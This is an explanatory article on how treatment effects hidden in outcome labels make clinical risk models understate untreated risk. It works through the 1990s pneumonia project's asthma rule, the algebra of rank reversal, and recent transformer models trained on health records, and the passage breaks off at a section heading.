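# Proxy labels in clinical risk prediction: how past treatment can make high-risk patients look safe

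## What a clinical risk model predicts and what its label records

A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of some event, such as death within 30 days or a heart attack within ten years. Some models are short formulas that a doctor could work out on paper, while others use machine learning. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that counted 263 models in obstetrics and another that counted 606 for Covid-19. Doctors and hospitals use the models' predictions to help decide who gets treatment, a bed or closer follow-up.

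Most of these models learn from the records of patients who were already being treated. Where the treatment worked, fewer patients died than would have died without it. A model fitted to these records can rate a patient as safe because similar patients received treatment that this patient may not get.

### Building and testing a model

Developers start with the records of past patients. From each record they take features (also called predictors), which are facts a doctor would already have when asking for a prediction, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. They also choose a label, the recorded value that they train the model to predict, such as death in hospital. They then fit the model by searching for the settings that bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels. In logistic regression, the usual starting point for a yes-or-no outcome, the settings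 are weights on the features. The model adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A neural network has far more settings and can capture more complex patterns, but it is also trained to predict the label.

A model with many parameters and few patients can fit chance patterns in its data and then predict poorly for new patients. Developers therefore test models on held-out patients, whose records were not used for fitting. The simplest way is to split the records at random, say 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. Efthimiou and colleagues prefer methods that waste less data, such as dividing the records into ten parts and using each part once as the test set. External validation is a harder test that applies the finished model to a separate dataset, often from another hospital or country.

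In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model has eight predictors, and its developers fitted it to 2,188 patients from the western United States, of whom 135 died. Riley and colleagues tested it on the other 38,642 patients in the same trial dataset, using two standard measures.

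The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the model ranks every such pair correctly. The heart attack model reached 0.81, so in about 81 of every 100 pairs the patient who died had the higher score. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should die. The heart attack model was well calibrated for predictions up to about 15% but overestimated the risk beyond 20%. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

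Both measures compare predictions with the label. Held-out patients usually come from the same hospitals as the patients in the fitting data and received similar care, so care affected the labels in both groups in the same way. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the reliance on such tests the "label-matching" view of accuracy. He objects that a perfect match with the labels doesn't show that the labels were the right thing to predict.

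### What hospitals do with the score

Decisions based on a risk score usually depend on a threshold. In Britain, doctors use a family of models called QRISK to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that national guidelines tell them to consider statins for anyone above 10%. A threshold can also determine who is admitted to hospital. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s that planned to treat low-risk patients as outpatients and admit high-risk ones. Health systems can also use scores to help decide which inpatients to discharge and which patients to enrol in a programme of extra care.

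In all of these uses, the score helps decide whether a patient gets a treatment, and the treatment changes the chance of the event the score predicts. The statement "this patient's risk is 8%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what care the patient is assumed to receive.

### Three quantities that share the name "risk"

Some notation from statistics makes the missing part explicit. Let $X$ stand for a patient's features. Let $T$ be 1 if the patient receives the treatment in question and 0 if not. Each patient then has two potential outcomes:

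- $Y(0)$, the outcome if the patient goes without the treatment;
- $Y(1)$, the outcome if the patient receives it.

Outcomes are coded 1 for death and 0 for survival. The recorded outcome $Y$ equals $Y(1)$ for treated patients and $Y(0)$ for untreated ones. A doctor cannot both admit a patient and send the same patient home that night, so even careful records will always lack one of the two outcomes. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025), like most of the field, uses the term "counterfactual outcome" for the outcome under the treatment that the patient did not receive.

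Suppose a hospital sees 100 pneumonia patients whose records look alike. If it sent them all home, 20 would die, and if it admitted them all, 5 would die. Doctors admit 80 of them, chosen without regard to anything else that affects survival. Among the admitted patients 4 die (5% of 80), and among those sent home another 4 die (20% of 20), so the hospital records 8 deaths.

| Quantity | In symbols | In the example | Question it answers |
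|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under past care | $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ | 8% | How many such patients die if doctors go on treating them as before? |
| Untreated risk | $P(Y(0)=1 \mid X)$ | 20% | How many die if the treatment is absent? |
| Benefit of treatment | $P(Y(0)=1 \mid X) - P(Y(1)=1 \mid X)$ | 15 percentage points | How many deaths does the treatment prevent? |

A model trained on the recorded deaths will learn the 8%. With enough data it will be well calibrated, because 8 in 100 such patients did die. A doctor who reads the figure as the chance of dying at home is out by a factor of two and a half. The recorded risk is a blend:

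$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(T=1 \mid X)\,P(Y(1)=1 \mid X, T=1) + P(T=0 \mid X)\,P(Y(0)=1 \mid X, T=0)$$

The first product comes from the treated patients and the second from the untreated. The more often doctors treated patients of a given kind, and the better the treatment worked, the further the blend falls below the untreated risk. Fitting the model only to untreated patients is not enough to fix this. The formula's last term is the death rate among patients whom doctors chose not to treat, and in real hospitals they may have chosen for reasons that were not recorded. The example assumed there were no such reasons.

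"Untreated" means without the treatment being decided on. If the decision is whether to admit a patient with pneumonia, a patient who takes antibiotics at home still counts as untreated. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) make the same point about Covid-19 in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*. When a hospital is deciding who gets one of its few intensive care beds, the treatment is intensive care, and antivirals and steroids can count as usual care.

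The same shortage of beds shows how untreated risk differs from benefit. A hospital might use untreated risk to give beds to the patients who would fare worst without them, or risk with treatment to give them to those with the best prospects in intensive care. It needs both to find the patients a bed would help most. A patient who will die with or without a bed has the highest possible untreated risk but would not benefit from one. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of prediction models in neurology, warns against using prognostic models to select treatments, since a high predicted risk does not establish that a given therapy will help.

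Developers and users regularly confuse these quantities. QRISK3, a recent version of QRISK, is a well-documented case. Its developers started from people who were not taking statins but ignored statins that people began afterwards. Treatment that begins after the prediction and before the outcome is called treatment drop-in. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction meets causal inference* that the resulting score describes a population in which some people will go on to receive statins. Anyone who treats the score as untreated risk when deciding on statins will underestimate that risk and may undertreat.

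Prosepe and colleagues checked 33 early Covid-19 models for this fault. For 21, the developers recommended the model for decisions about starting treatment but had not estimated a risk that suits those decisions. For another 7, it was unclear which risk the model estimated, and only 5 had an analysis that clearly matched the model's purpose.

The choice can move the number a good deal. Using Dutch records of 22,251 hospital patients, Prosepe and colleagues computed four 28-day risks for the same 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions:

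- 46% for death or admission to intensive care, whichever came first;
- 40% for death under the care of the time;
- 39% for death if nobody went to intensive care;
- 33% for death before reaching intensive care.

The 39% is almost certainly too low, since taking intensive care away should raise the risk above 40%. Prosepe and colleagues attribute this to missing data on breathing rate and blood oxygen, which influence both who goes to intensive care and who dies. Their figures therefore show that the definition of risk matters, but not how large the gap in risk was between past care and no intensive care.

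In other settings the gap may be small. Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, simulated what would have happened to about 700 men with prostate cancer if none had had surgery to remove the prostate. In that simulated population, a model fitted to the ordinary records reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.84 for a model refitted to the simulated data, and its calibration was nearly as good. However, only 48 of the men had developed metastases, and the estimated effect of surgery on metastasis was consistent with no effect, so the result gives little guidance for treatments that clearly save lives.

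### Where target and label part

The target is the quantity someone needs to know to make a decision. For the choice between a hospital bed and home, the target is the risk of death if the patient goes home. A proxy label is a label that developers use in place of a target they did not or could not record. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write $Y^*$ for the target and $Y$ for the proxy, and they describe several reasons the two can differ. Three of these reasons matter most in medicine.

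1. Treatment altered the outcome. A patient whom intensive care saved enters the records as a survivor, just like a patient who was never in danger.
2. The label measures the use of services. If a health system looks for its sickest members by training a model on spending, a sick person who seldom saw a doctor will look healthy.
3. The outcome is on record only for patients who had a test. When triage staff send someone home without a diagnostic workup, the file shows no disease whether or not the person had it.

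Better data entry can't correct for treatment that altered the outcome. Tal observes that there is no reason to suspect that anyone miscounted the deaths in the pneumonia project. The labels were accurate, but they recorded the wrong quantity for the decision. Tal describes the right quantity as mortality if all patients had received the same quality of care. This is close to untreated risk but not identical to it, because "the same care" could mean a hospital bed for everyone or for no one. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, define their risk score more specifically as the probability of a bad outcome under no treatment. Their definition is easier to use when deciding who should get a scarce treatment.

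Past care can also distort a label the other way, making patients look less likely to recover than they are. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. The target was whether a patient would recover if life support continued. Nobody could observe this outcome for 1,429 of them, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another fatal event, such as organ failure, came first. Developers have often labelled all such patients as failing to recover. Shen and colleagues warn that models trained on these labels largely learn when doctors used to stop treatment.

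Whether a label counts as a proxy depends on the decision. Caruana illustrates this with two users of a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. An insurance company wants to know how many policyholders will die so that it can set premiums and reserve money for the care of those who survive. Its policyholders will receive ordinary care, including any extra attention that doctors give to people with asthma. The insurer therefore needs the risk under past care, so recorded deaths are the right label, and a model that takes asthma into account will make its estimates more accurate. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the risk without admission. For that decision, the same model, with the same AUC, can make patients with asthma look safer than they would be if they were not admitted.

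Van Geloven and colleagues note that a model that ignores later treatment applies to new patients only if doctors treat them much as they treated the patients in the original data. The insurer's estimates would therefore become inaccurate too if hospitals began sending asthma patients home because of the score.

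## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The asthma example comes from a research project on hospital costs. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and treating it cost over $3 billion that year. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care was cheaper and most people were more comfortable. As a first step, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die.

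### Choosing the safest patients

The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and covered stays that ended between July 1987 and December 1988. Cooper and colleagues selected adults admitted from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as their main diagnosis. They excluded patients with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes, and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. This left 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They fitted the models to 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The label was death in hospital within 60 days.

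Doctors on the project picked 46 variables that they knew or suspected were linked to death. These included age, ten illnesses besides pneumonia (asthma among them), examination findings such as breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray results. The database held the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours of the stay, so some values may date from after the decision to admit. It also used the same code for normal and missing findings, so a record that didn't mention asthma looked the same as one that ruled it out.

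The eight methods ranged from logistic regression to a neural network. One, a rule learner, produced if-then statements that a doctor could read. Another looked up the 400 most similar past patients and used their death rate as the prediction.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to compare these models, because nearly nine in ten patients survived. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) showed this with the project's rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their most accurate set of rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly by labeling almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. They then set the penalty for a missed death at 30 times the penalty for a false alarm. Accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients the new rules classified as low-risk, about a third of the total, died. This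 1% death rate was roughly what the project's doctors had asked for.

Cooper and colleagues built their comparison on the same idea. For each model they varied the threshold for predicting survival and recorded two numbers, the fraction of patients the model predicted would survive and the error rate within that group:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{deaths among patients predicted to survive}}{\text{number of patients predicted to survive}}$$

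A useful model would identify a large low-risk group in which few patients die. In a group picked at random, about 11% would die, the same as the overall death rate. For seven of the eight models, no more than two patients died among the tenth of test patients rated safest, about 435 people. When each model predicted survival for about 30% of patients, some 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% of them died.

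No method was clearly best. For groups of between 10% and 60% of patients, the models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need from about 27,000 to 2.6 million patients to distinguish logistic regression from each of the other models, depending on the model. Logistic regression may also have had a small unfair advantage, because its developers had used all 14,199 patients, including the test patients, when they first screened its variables.

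One percentage point is a loose standard when the error rates are so low, though. Error rates of 0.5% and 1.4% are within a point of each other, but the second means almost three times as many deaths. When Cooper and colleagues split the patients into fitting and test sets many times, the neural network beat the method based on similar patients at every group size. In the safest 30%, for example, the average error rates were 0.9% and 1.5%.

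### The step from hospital to home

All 14,199 patients in the database were inpatients. If $T=1$ means admission to hospital, every recorded outcome was therefore $Y(1)$, the outcome with admission. The decision to send someone home depends on $Y(0)$, the outcome without admission, which the database did not contain for any patient.

Cooper and colleagues recognized the gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death when treated in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. In symbols, they needed a very small $P(Y(1)=1 \mid X)$ to imply a very small $P(Y(0)=1 \mid X)$. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated the same assumption two years earlier.

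The assumption is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with mild pneumonia, who would probably recover anywhere. It fails for patients whose risk is low because of their hospital care. A doctor can't use a low inpatient death rate to tell these two kinds of patient apart, even with data from more inpatients.

Cooper and colleagues wrote that an ideal dataset would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home. They judged such a trial unethical because it would probably send home some severely ill patients whom doctors would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital. This objection is weaker for patients whom doctors already consider borderline, but the paper does not discuss a trial limited to them.

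Instead, they suggested randomly assigning doctors to see or not see a model's prediction before deciding where to treat a patient. The model would be considered useful if patients whose doctors saw the prediction did at least as well as the others and more of them stayed at home. Another team later ran a broadly similar controlled trial with a different mortality model. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial covered 1,743 patients and found that giving doctors the model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

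The 1997 researchers also planned to use a second dataset that included people treated at home, which would give them some outcomes without hospital admission. It could not replace a randomised trial, because doctors had chosen who went home.

### The asthma rule and the decision to shelve the neural network

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This made little medical sense, since asthma makes breathing harder and pneumonia inflames the lungs.

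Caruana and colleagues attribute the rule to the care these patients received. Doctors usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia to hospital and straight on to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. On this account, the rule described the records accurately, but using it to decide whom to admit would be dangerous, because patients with asthma would be at much higher risk if they stayed at home.

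The project had planned to test a model in a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate because it made the most accurate predictions. But it had no rules for the researchers to read. The 1997 network contained about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues had already noted that it was hard to inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network must have too.

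The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network could learn to associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommend sending them home. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could interpret, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but its developers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

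The neural network was therefore never used to guide patient care, and there is no record of it harming anyone. Retellings sometimes leave this out, and they can give the impression that someone caught the network making the mistake. According to the 2015 account, researchers inferred the network's mistake from the rule learner's. The account reports no test of how the network's predictions changed when a patient had asthma. The inference is sensible, since the network had asthma among its inputs and learned from the same outcomes.

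It's harder to say when the asthma rule first appeared in print. Ambrosino and colleagues, whom the 2015 paper cites for the rule learner, printed two sample rules. One predicted low risk for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood, and the other predicted high risk for patients with very low blood pressure. Cooper and colleagues gave the same two examples in 1997. Both papers list asthma as a variable, but neither prints a rule about it. The project's 2005 paper describes 35 rules learned from the second dataset. Those rules used 22 variables, and asthma was not one of them.

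The rule is absent from the project's main papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 but appears in the 2015 paper. It may have appeared elsewhere before then. *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999) covers improving rule-based models with doctors' knowledge, and the asthma rule would have been a natural example there. Rich Caruana worked on the 1997 and 2005 studies, so the 2015 account comes from someone who was involved. But it is a recollection published about twenty years after the events, without the original rule set or its statistics.

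### How much accuracy the project gave up

Caruana and colleagues present the decision as a sacrifice of accuracy, reporting that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. These figures almost certainly come from different patients than those in the 1997 study, which found that all eight models performed about equally well. The 2015 paper does not name the dataset with the wide gap, but the figures match those in the 2005 study it cites.

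| | 1997 dataset | 2005 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all inpatients | 2,287, some treated at home |
| Outcome predicted | Death in hospital | Death within 30 days, a severe complication or certain intensive care admissions |
| Test patients | 4,352 | 686 |
| AUC of logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| AUC of the best neural network | About 0.02 higher | 0.863 |

The network's lead on the 1997 patients was small by either measure. Its lead in the 2005 data is wide, but depends on an odd result for logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues fitted each model several times with increasing numbers of patients. Logistic regression reached 0.829 with 800 patients and 0.828 with 1,200, then dropped to 0.774 with the full 1,601. More data should not normally make a model worse, and the researchers suggest that the way they selected its variables may have caused the drop. If logistic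 regression had kept its score from 1,200 patients, the network's lead would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.09.

Two readable models did nearly as well as the network on the same 686 test patients. The rule learner scored 0.851, and a simple Bayesian model, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence, scored 0.854. Neither score differed significantly from the network's 0.863. The project would therefore have lost little accuracy by choosing either of these models, which doctors could check.

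In the 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues also estimated how much American hospitals might save by following a neural network's advice on admissions, though they stressed that the estimate was preliminary. Some of the researchers who had worked on the shelved network were evidently still interested, at least in theory, in using one to guide admissions.

### The same pattern in a newer model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve, which shows how the predicted risk rises or falls with that variable. Their version also allows some pairs of variables to act together:

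$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average level of risk, each $f_j$ is the curve for one variable and each $f_{ij}$ is the surface for a pair of variables. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a term that adds 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs. A doctor could look at every term and flatten or redraw any that seemed dangerous.

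Caruana and colleagues split the patients into fitting and test groups the same way the 1997 study did. The additive model with pairs reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They describe these differences as "not huge". Their main point was that a readable model could match or beat the unreadable ones.

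The new model's asthma term was also negative, so it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and the original project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, since patients with these conditions may receive earlier and more aggressive care. They recommended further investigation before changing the terms.

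Earlier care and more aggressive care have different implications for a decision about admission. A patient who sees a doctor on the second day of an illness instead of the fifth has already benefited before the admission decision, and keeps at least some of that benefit if sent home. But a patient who needs intensive care to survive won't get it at home.

The asthma term also has to be read together with another of the model's 46 variables, the number of other illnesses a patient has. Asthma is one of the ten illnesses counted. On the curve for that count, patients with one other illness have a higher predicted risk than patients with none. A patient whose only other illness is asthma therefore gets a reduction from the asthma term and a small increase from the count, so the asthma curve alone overstates how much asthma lowers the predicted risk. Part of the asthma curve's downward slope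 may only reflect that asthma is less deadly than illnesses such as cancer or heart failure. This does not explain the original rule, which, according to the 2015 account, compared patients with asthma to pneumonia patients in general.

### Was intensive care the reason?

The intensive care explanation is plausible but has not been established, although writers on machine learning often repeat it as fact. It may have come from doctors who knew how hospitals treated these patients. Caruana and colleagues also state it as fact, but they don't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how many of them died there. None of the 46 variables recorded intensive care, so no model fitted to them could separate its effect from other reasons for surviving.

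The hospitals had admitted everyone in the data, so admission itself can't explain the pattern. If treatment was the cause, patients with asthma must have received something in hospital that others did not. Intensive care fits, but patients there usually die more often than other inpatients because they are sicker. If patients with asthma routinely went there and still died less often than average, doctors must have sent many of them as a precaution, at a stage when other patients would have gone to an ordinary ward. In that case, some of their better survival could reflect milder illness.

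Patients with asthma may also differ from other pneumonia patients in ways that have nothing to do with intensive care. They may be younger, for example, or smoke less, and either difference would tend to lower their death rate wherever doctors treated them. Other possible explanations concern what happens before admission:

- Doctors may admit people with asthma at a milder stage of pneumonia, because they worry about the combination.
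- People with asthma may seek help sooner, since they already watch their breathing and often have a regular doctor.
- Many of them take inhaled steroids, which might dampen harmful inflammation in the lungs.

The 1997 variables can rule out very little of this. They include age, which the additive model adjusted for, so youth alone is unlikely to explain the negative asthma term, though it could still explain much of the original rule. They include several signs of severity, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, but doctors also react to things a database leaves out, such as how a patient looks. Smoking, steroid use and the time since symptoms began are missing.

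| Explanation | Covered by the 46 variables? | Would the protection last if the patient went home? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | No | No |
| Younger age | Yes | Yes |
| Less smoking | No | Yes |
| Milder illness at admission | Partly | Yes, if the illness stayed mild |
| Seeking care sooner | No | Probably, at least in part |
| Inhaled steroids | No | Yes, if the patient kept taking them |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the safety of sending a patient home depends on how much each contributes. If intensive care accounts for most of the difference, the rule would have led to deaths among people with asthma. If the difference is mostly due to age, smoking and milder illness, many of those people were at lower risk, and using a model that ignored this would lead to some unnecessary admissions. In either case, the 1997 data can't support the claim that patients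 with asthma would have been at much higher risk outside hospital, because nobody in those data had stayed at home.

The project's second dataset had much of the data needed for a better test. Cooper and colleagues list asthma, smoking, recent steroid use and the number of days since the patient first saw a doctor among its variables. The dataset also recorded intensive care admissions and the reasons for them, and it included patients treated at home. Researchers could have checked whether patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than equally ill patients without it, and whether the asthma patients' advantage disappeared after adjusting for smoking and early treatment. None of the project's papers from 1995, 1997, 2005 or 2015 reports such a comparison.

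Among the readable models fitted to that dataset, asthma appeared in neither the 35 rules nor the 102 variables of the logistic regression model built from all 1,601 fitting patients. This is only weak evidence against a protective effect. The models were fitted to 1,601 patients, compared with 9,847 in the earlier study, so they could more easily have missed a real effect. The outcome was also broader than death and counted some intensive care admissions as bad results, so a patient saved by intensive care could be recorded as a failure.

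## How effective care can reverse the apparent order of risk

The old pneumonia records aren't enough to establish why patients with asthma died less often than others. But simple algebra shows how effective a treatment must be, and how unevenly doctors must give it, before a model predicts a lower risk for a high-risk group than for a low-risk one.

### The size of the error

Take a group of patients whose records look alike. Let $e$ be the share of them whom doctors treat, $r_0$ their untreated risk and $r_1$ their risk with treatment. Assume for now that doctors choose whom to treat within the group for reasons unrelated to survival. Treated patients then die at the rate $r_1$ and the rest at the rate $r_0$, so the recorded risk $m$ is

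$$m = e\,r_1 + (1-e)\,r_0 = r_0 - e\,(r_0 - r_1)$$

The second form shows that recorded risk understates untreated risk by $e(r_0 - r_1)$, the share of patients treated multiplied by the benefit of treatment. This product is also the number of deaths that past care prevented per patient in the group.

In practice, doctors tend to treat the patients who look worst, often for reasons they don't write down. The formula still holds if it uses the average benefit *among treated patients* instead of the whole group's average. Treatment prevents deaths only in the people who receive it, so the shortfall is exactly $e$ times their average benefit. If doctors are good at picking the patients who gain most, the shortfall is larger than the group's average benefit would suggest. If the treatment does harm, the shortfall is negative and the recorded risk is too high.

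### When two groups change places

Suppose group A has a higher untreated risk than group B. A model trained on recorded deaths will rank A below B when

$$e_A(r_{0A} - r_{1A}) - e_B(r_{0B} - r_{1B}) > r_{0A} - r_{0B}$$

The apparent order of risk reverses only if care prevented more deaths per patient in group A than in group B, by a margin larger than the gap between their untreated risks.

Clinical trials often report a treatment's effect as a proportion, $k = (r_0 - r_1)/r_0$. The recorded risk is then $r_0(1 - ek)$, and the groups change places when

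$$\frac{r_{0A}}{r_{0B}} < \frac{1 - e_B k_B}{1 - e_A k_A}$$

If doctors treat both groups equally often and the treatment cuts risk by the same proportion in each, the right-hand side is 1 and the order can't change. Both observed risks will be lower than the untreated risks, but the ranking will be correct. If the treatment does no harm in group B, the right-hand side can't exceed $1/(1 - k_A)$, so a weak treatment can reverse the order only when the two groups' untreated risks are close. For example, a drug that lowers risk by a quarter can reverse the order only if group A's untreated risk is less than 1.33 times group B's, even if everyone in A takes the drug and nobody in B does.

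The following example and its figures are invented, not taken from the pneumonia project. The treatment is admission, and doctors admit most patients with asthma but few of the others.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk, $r_0$ | 25% | 12% |
| Risk if admitted, $r_1$ | 6% | 5% |
| Share admitted, $e$ | 90% | 20% |
| Shortfall, $e(r_0 - r_1)$ | 17.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Recorded risk, $m$ | 7.9% | 10.6% |

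The shortfalls differ by 15.7 percentage points and the untreated risks by only 13, so the order reverses. If the hospital starts using the model and admits only patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%, it will send patients with asthma home and admit everyone else. Expected deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma will then rise from 79 to 250. Both untreated risks are above 10%, so a model that predicted untreated risk would have led the hospital to admit both groups.

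The hospital's overall death rate might not reveal the problem. Suppose it sees 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Deaths would fall from 1,033 under the old practice to 700 under the new one. The hospital now admits all 9,000 patients without asthma instead of 1,800, which prevents 504 deaths, while 171 more patients with asthma die. Few hospitals could find that many beds, but the overall rate can hide harm on a smaller scale whenever using a model leads to more care for a large group and less for a small one. Staff would have to count deaths separately for patients with asthma to see the harm.

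Even a correct ranking would not make the prediction safe. In this example, patients with asthma appear to be the lower-risk group once doctors admit more than about 76% of them. At 75%, the model would still correctly rank them as the higher-risk group, but it would estimate their risk at 10.75%, less than half their true risk if untreated.

### Why good test results don't rule it out

The model in the example would pass the usual tests. As in the training data, doctors admitted 90% of the held-out patients with asthma, and 7.9% of them died, so the model's calibration looks perfect.

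A developer who chooses between models by their test AUC can even pick the one that ranks risk backwards. Suppose asthma is the only feature and the test set contains 1,000 patients from each group. A model that ranks asthma as safer gets an AUC of 0.54. A model that correctly ranks asthma as more dangerous gets 0.46, which is worse than guessing. If nobody had received the treatment, the first model would have scored 0.39 and the second 0.61. Testing at another hospital won't reveal the error if doctors there treat asthma the same way.

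More data can't fix the error. Write $\hat{m}$ for the model's prediction and split its distance from untreated risk into two parts:

$$\hat{m} - r_0 = (\hat{m} - m) + (m - r_0)$$

The first part is estimation error, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. With 1,000 asthma patients, the standard error of a simple estimate of their death rate is about 0.9 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is below 0.1. The second part stays at −17.1 points however many patients there are. The usual training methods favor predictions close to $m$, so a model with unlimited data would predict 7.9%.

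Making the model more flexible only brings it closer to $m$, which can make decisions worse. If the hospital with 10,000 patients used a cruder model that ignored asthma, every patient would get the average recorded risk of 10.3%, and the hospital would admit them all. Adding asthma makes the model more accurate against the recorded deaths, but it moves the asthma patients, who are at higher risk without treatment, below the threshold. With more features still, a model can pick out narrow groups whom doctors almost always treated, and the shortfall in those groups may be larger than in the asthma group as a whole.

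### Large models trained on health records

Some recent models use much more data and are much more flexible. They use the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and treat a medical history as a sequence of events to continue. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research study. Delphi-2M uses a person's age, sex, past diagnoses, and broad categories for weight, smoking and drinking to estimate the future rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death.

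Its average AUC was about 0.76, and its AUC for death was 0.97. Predicted rates closely matched recorded cases. When Shmatko and colleagues applied it to 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining, the average AUC was 0.67. These are strong results for one model covering so many diseases, but they all compare predictions with what happened under the care people received.

Prescriptions are not among Delphi-2M's inputs, although Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding them. Many people with high blood pressure or diabetes take drugs that lower their risk of later illness. The model's forecast for someone with these diagnoses therefore reflects how similar people in the data were typically treated, and a reader can't tell how much of a low predicted rate depends on that treatment. Shmatko and colleagues warn against interpreting the patterns the model learned as causes one could act on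 to change a person's health.

Other models have been trained on far more patients. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites CoMET, which was trained on the records of 118 million patients from 310 health systems and generally matched or beat single-purpose models on 78 prediction tasks. The extra patients reduce estimation error, but treatment affected their outcomes too.

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, reviewed 119 studies of models that forecast the course of disease. They say most models in practical use forecast under "observed care", and they call reading such forecasts as treatment effects "semantic overreach". They warn that a model can predict recorded outcomes very well and still give systematically biased estimates of what a treatment does, and that making a model more expressive does not in itself make it causally valid.

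Users are most tempted to read too much into models that include treatments in the patient's history, because they can add a drug to the record, run the model again and see how the forecast changes. Lyu and colleagues tested this with TWICE, a model they trained on 127,332 intensive care patients at one American health system. It predicts an event by generating 50 possible futures for a patient and counting how many contain the event. On 19 tasks its average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional alternatives.

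They then inserted drugs with known effects. The forecasts reproduced known side effects and barely changed for an inert drug. But for the measurements a drug is meant to correct, the right drug and one with the opposite effect moved the forecast in the same direction. Lyu and colleagues say they would expect this if the model treats a drug order as a sign of illness. Doctors start vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering. A model trained on their records may therefore predict lower blood pressure after someone adds a vasopressor.

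This error has a different cause from the one in the asthma example. In that example, the model had no record of the treatment, and the treatment's benefit was hidden in the label. In TWICE, the treatment is an input, and the model associates it with the reason doctors gave it. A model can make either error and still have a high AUC.

Checking that most drugs move the forecast in the right direction is also not enough. Lyu and colleagues cite another model, FlatASCEND, that passed this check for most drugs but failed a control in which the correct answer was no effect. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) similarly warns that differences between simulated futures may reflect how doctors select patients for treatment. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulated changes to the histories of Covid-19 patients but not alternative treatments, citing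 unresolved methodological problems.

### Treatment drop-in in heart-risk scores

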